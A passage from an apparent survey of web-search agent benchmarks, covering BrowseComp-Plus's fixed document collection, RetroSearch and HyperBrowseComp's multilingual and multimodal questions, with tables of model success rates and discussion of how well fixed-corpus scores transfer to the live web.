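The relaxed score helps the weaker models most because they more often stop before the list is complete. It also passes an agent that correctly leaves out an item the reference wrongly includes, while the strict test fails that agent. But if the reference is missing a correct item, as can happen in DeepSearchQA, an agent that finds it fails both tests.

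### Storing the pages

A correct reference answer can become outdated. CMASS rejected an older benchmark's question about how many times an author had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize, and the author was shortlisted again after the question was written. Pages also move or disappear, which is partly why many Mind2Web tasks became unusable.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find pages that support every clue. o3 failed on 124 questions, and the team couldn't download all the pages for another 137. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the rest and adding missing evidence, and 830 questions passed.

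To find pages that would mislead an agent, the team also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, then added the pages that Google returned. On average, a question has 6.1 documents with evidence, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and 76 misleading documents.

With a fixed set of documents, researchers can change one part of the harness at a time. The table compares two search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a model that ranks them by how close their meaning is to the query's.

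| Model | Success rate with BM25 (%) | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

The better search method raised every score, but by different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third with BM25 and last with the better method. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents directly, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence.

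The labelled documents also let researchers see where a run went wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six newer models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same tools. For five of the models, 52–64% of failed runs never retrieved a document containing the answer. More searching did not correspond to higher success rates. GLM 5.1 had the highest success rate, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 38.0%, with a median of 33.

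Liang and colleagues attribute only 23% of failures to missing searches. The two figures measure different things, though, because they labelled the earliest decisive mistake in each run. An agent that dismissed the right candidate early and never found the answer would count as mishandling candidates. They also excluded runs without a final answer.

### What a fixed collection leaves out

The document collection in BrowseComp-Plus is much smaller than the web and richer in evidence. Up to 5% of its documents are evidence for at least one question. The benchmark also excludes the 436 BrowseComp questions whose evidence the team couldn't find, download or verify, and these may well be harder than average.

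BrowseComp-Plus tested whether the size of the document collection affects results by adding general web pages until it had 9.8 million documents. The paper calls this about 10 times the original size, but it is nearly 100 times. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding model and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The paper concludes that the larger collection doesn't change the ranking of search methods. The order held in this test, but the embedding model's lead shrank from 7 points to less than 2, and the test covered only two weak models.

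Later work pairs BrowseComp questions with other document collections. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, uses three versions: BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 232 questions with evidence in Wikipedia, and a version that uses the 553 million documents of ClimbMix. ClimbMix was not assembled around the questions, so it is closer to the real web in that respect, but this version can include only questions with enough evidence in the collection.

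RetroSearch, which the company FutureSearch built for its 2025 benchmark Deep Research Bench, lets an agent search and open pages as usual but gives it copies that FutureSearch saved earlier. This keeps more of the feel of the live web and lets testers give a new model the same pages as an old one. However, a new model may search for pages that nobody saved, which would make it look worse than it is.

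### Do stored pages predict live scores?

FutureSearch reports that agents performed about as well with RetroSearch as on the live web. This is the most direct evidence that stored pages can substitute for live ones, but it covers only one set of tasks and agents from 2025.

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus differ from scores on the live web. In the test by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 68.6% and Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2%, which is 14 to 15 points below the 83.4% and 83.2% that the models' developers report on the live web. The scores were lower even though the fixed collection contains evidence for every question. The harness could explain much of the gap, since each search returned only five short excerpts and 16.5% of Kimi's runs ended without an answer.

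General patterns seem to transfer better to the live web. Liu and colleagues also ran BrowseComp with live search and again found little connection between how much agents searched and how good their answers were. A fixed collection is therefore well suited to comparing search methods or diagnosing failures, but its scores aren't reliable forecasts of performance on the live web.

### HyperBrowseComp: other languages, images and video

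A fixed text collection also can't test an agent's ability to find a fact in a video or on a map. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, October 2026) contains 423 questions for the live web, written from scratch by fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English. About 64% of the questions need evidence other than plain text. In one, the agent has to find a moment in a video about a driving game, identify the real street it shows, and look up a nearby bank's annual figures.

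The team started with 500 questions and removed 77 that models could answer without web access. They also published the questions in encoded form, with a key, so that programs collecting web text are less likely to pick up the answers.

They tested five models with their developers' built-in search tools, and some of them again with a separate search service, Exa. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 31.7%, with built-in search, but fell to 22.2% with Exa. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 19.1% to 26.7% with Exa and used about 21 times as many tokens. The table gives each model's success rate in its better set-up.

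| Language | Questions | Gemini 3.7 Flash, built-in (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnamese | 25 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Arabic | 32 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| Filipino | 36 | 47.2 | 36.1 |
| Uzbek | 19 | 42.1 | 36.8 |
| Chinese | 34 | 41.2 | 29.4 |
| Telugu | 34 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Korean | 35 | 25.7 | 14.3 |
| Indonesian | 39 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Javanese | 35 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Russian | 22 | 22.7 | 9.1 |
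| Thai | 39 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Spanish | 35 | 20.0 | 34.3 |
| German | 38 | 13.2 | 21.1 |

Gemini's score gap between Vietnamese and German is far too large to be chance, but it probably reflects the questions more than the languages, since models are unlikely to understand Uzbek better than German. Each language has its own questions, written by different people, and the German ones may be harder.

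A small test with people supports this for some languages. Native speakers answered 6 of 10 questions correctly in Indonesian, 3 of 10 in Thai and 6 of 10 in Vietnamese, compared with 3, 3 and 7 for Gemini. Thai was hard for both, while Indonesian was hard mainly for Gemini. People spent an average of 90 minutes on each attempt.

The results by type of evidence are for the same two set-ups. A question can appear in several rows.

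| Evidence or task | Questions | Gemini 3.7 Flash, built-in (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages only | 41 | 43.9 | 39.0 |
| Tables | 43 | 39.5 | 32.6 |
| Audio | 45 | 37.8 | 17.8 |
| Video | 165 | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| PDFs, books and scans | 126 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| Arithmetic | 119 | 26.9 | 29.4 |
| Charts | 8 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Maps | 41 | 17.1 | 22.0 |
| Images | 78 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

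Both models did much worse on questions with images than on those that need only web pages. This may be partly because of the tools, since Exa returns a page's text but not its pictures. Aji and colleagues also tried Gemini 3.7 Flash in OWL, a multi-agent framework with tools for viewing images and videos, but it solved only 10.3% of the image questions. This result doesn't show whether the tools help, because 93 of OWL's 423 runs failed before producing an answer.

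All five models with built-in search failed on 244 of the questions (58%). A second annotator checked every question, but the faults found in BrowseComp suggest that some of these 244 may also have wrong or ambiguous reference answers. More questions will become unanswerable as videos and pages disappear from the web.
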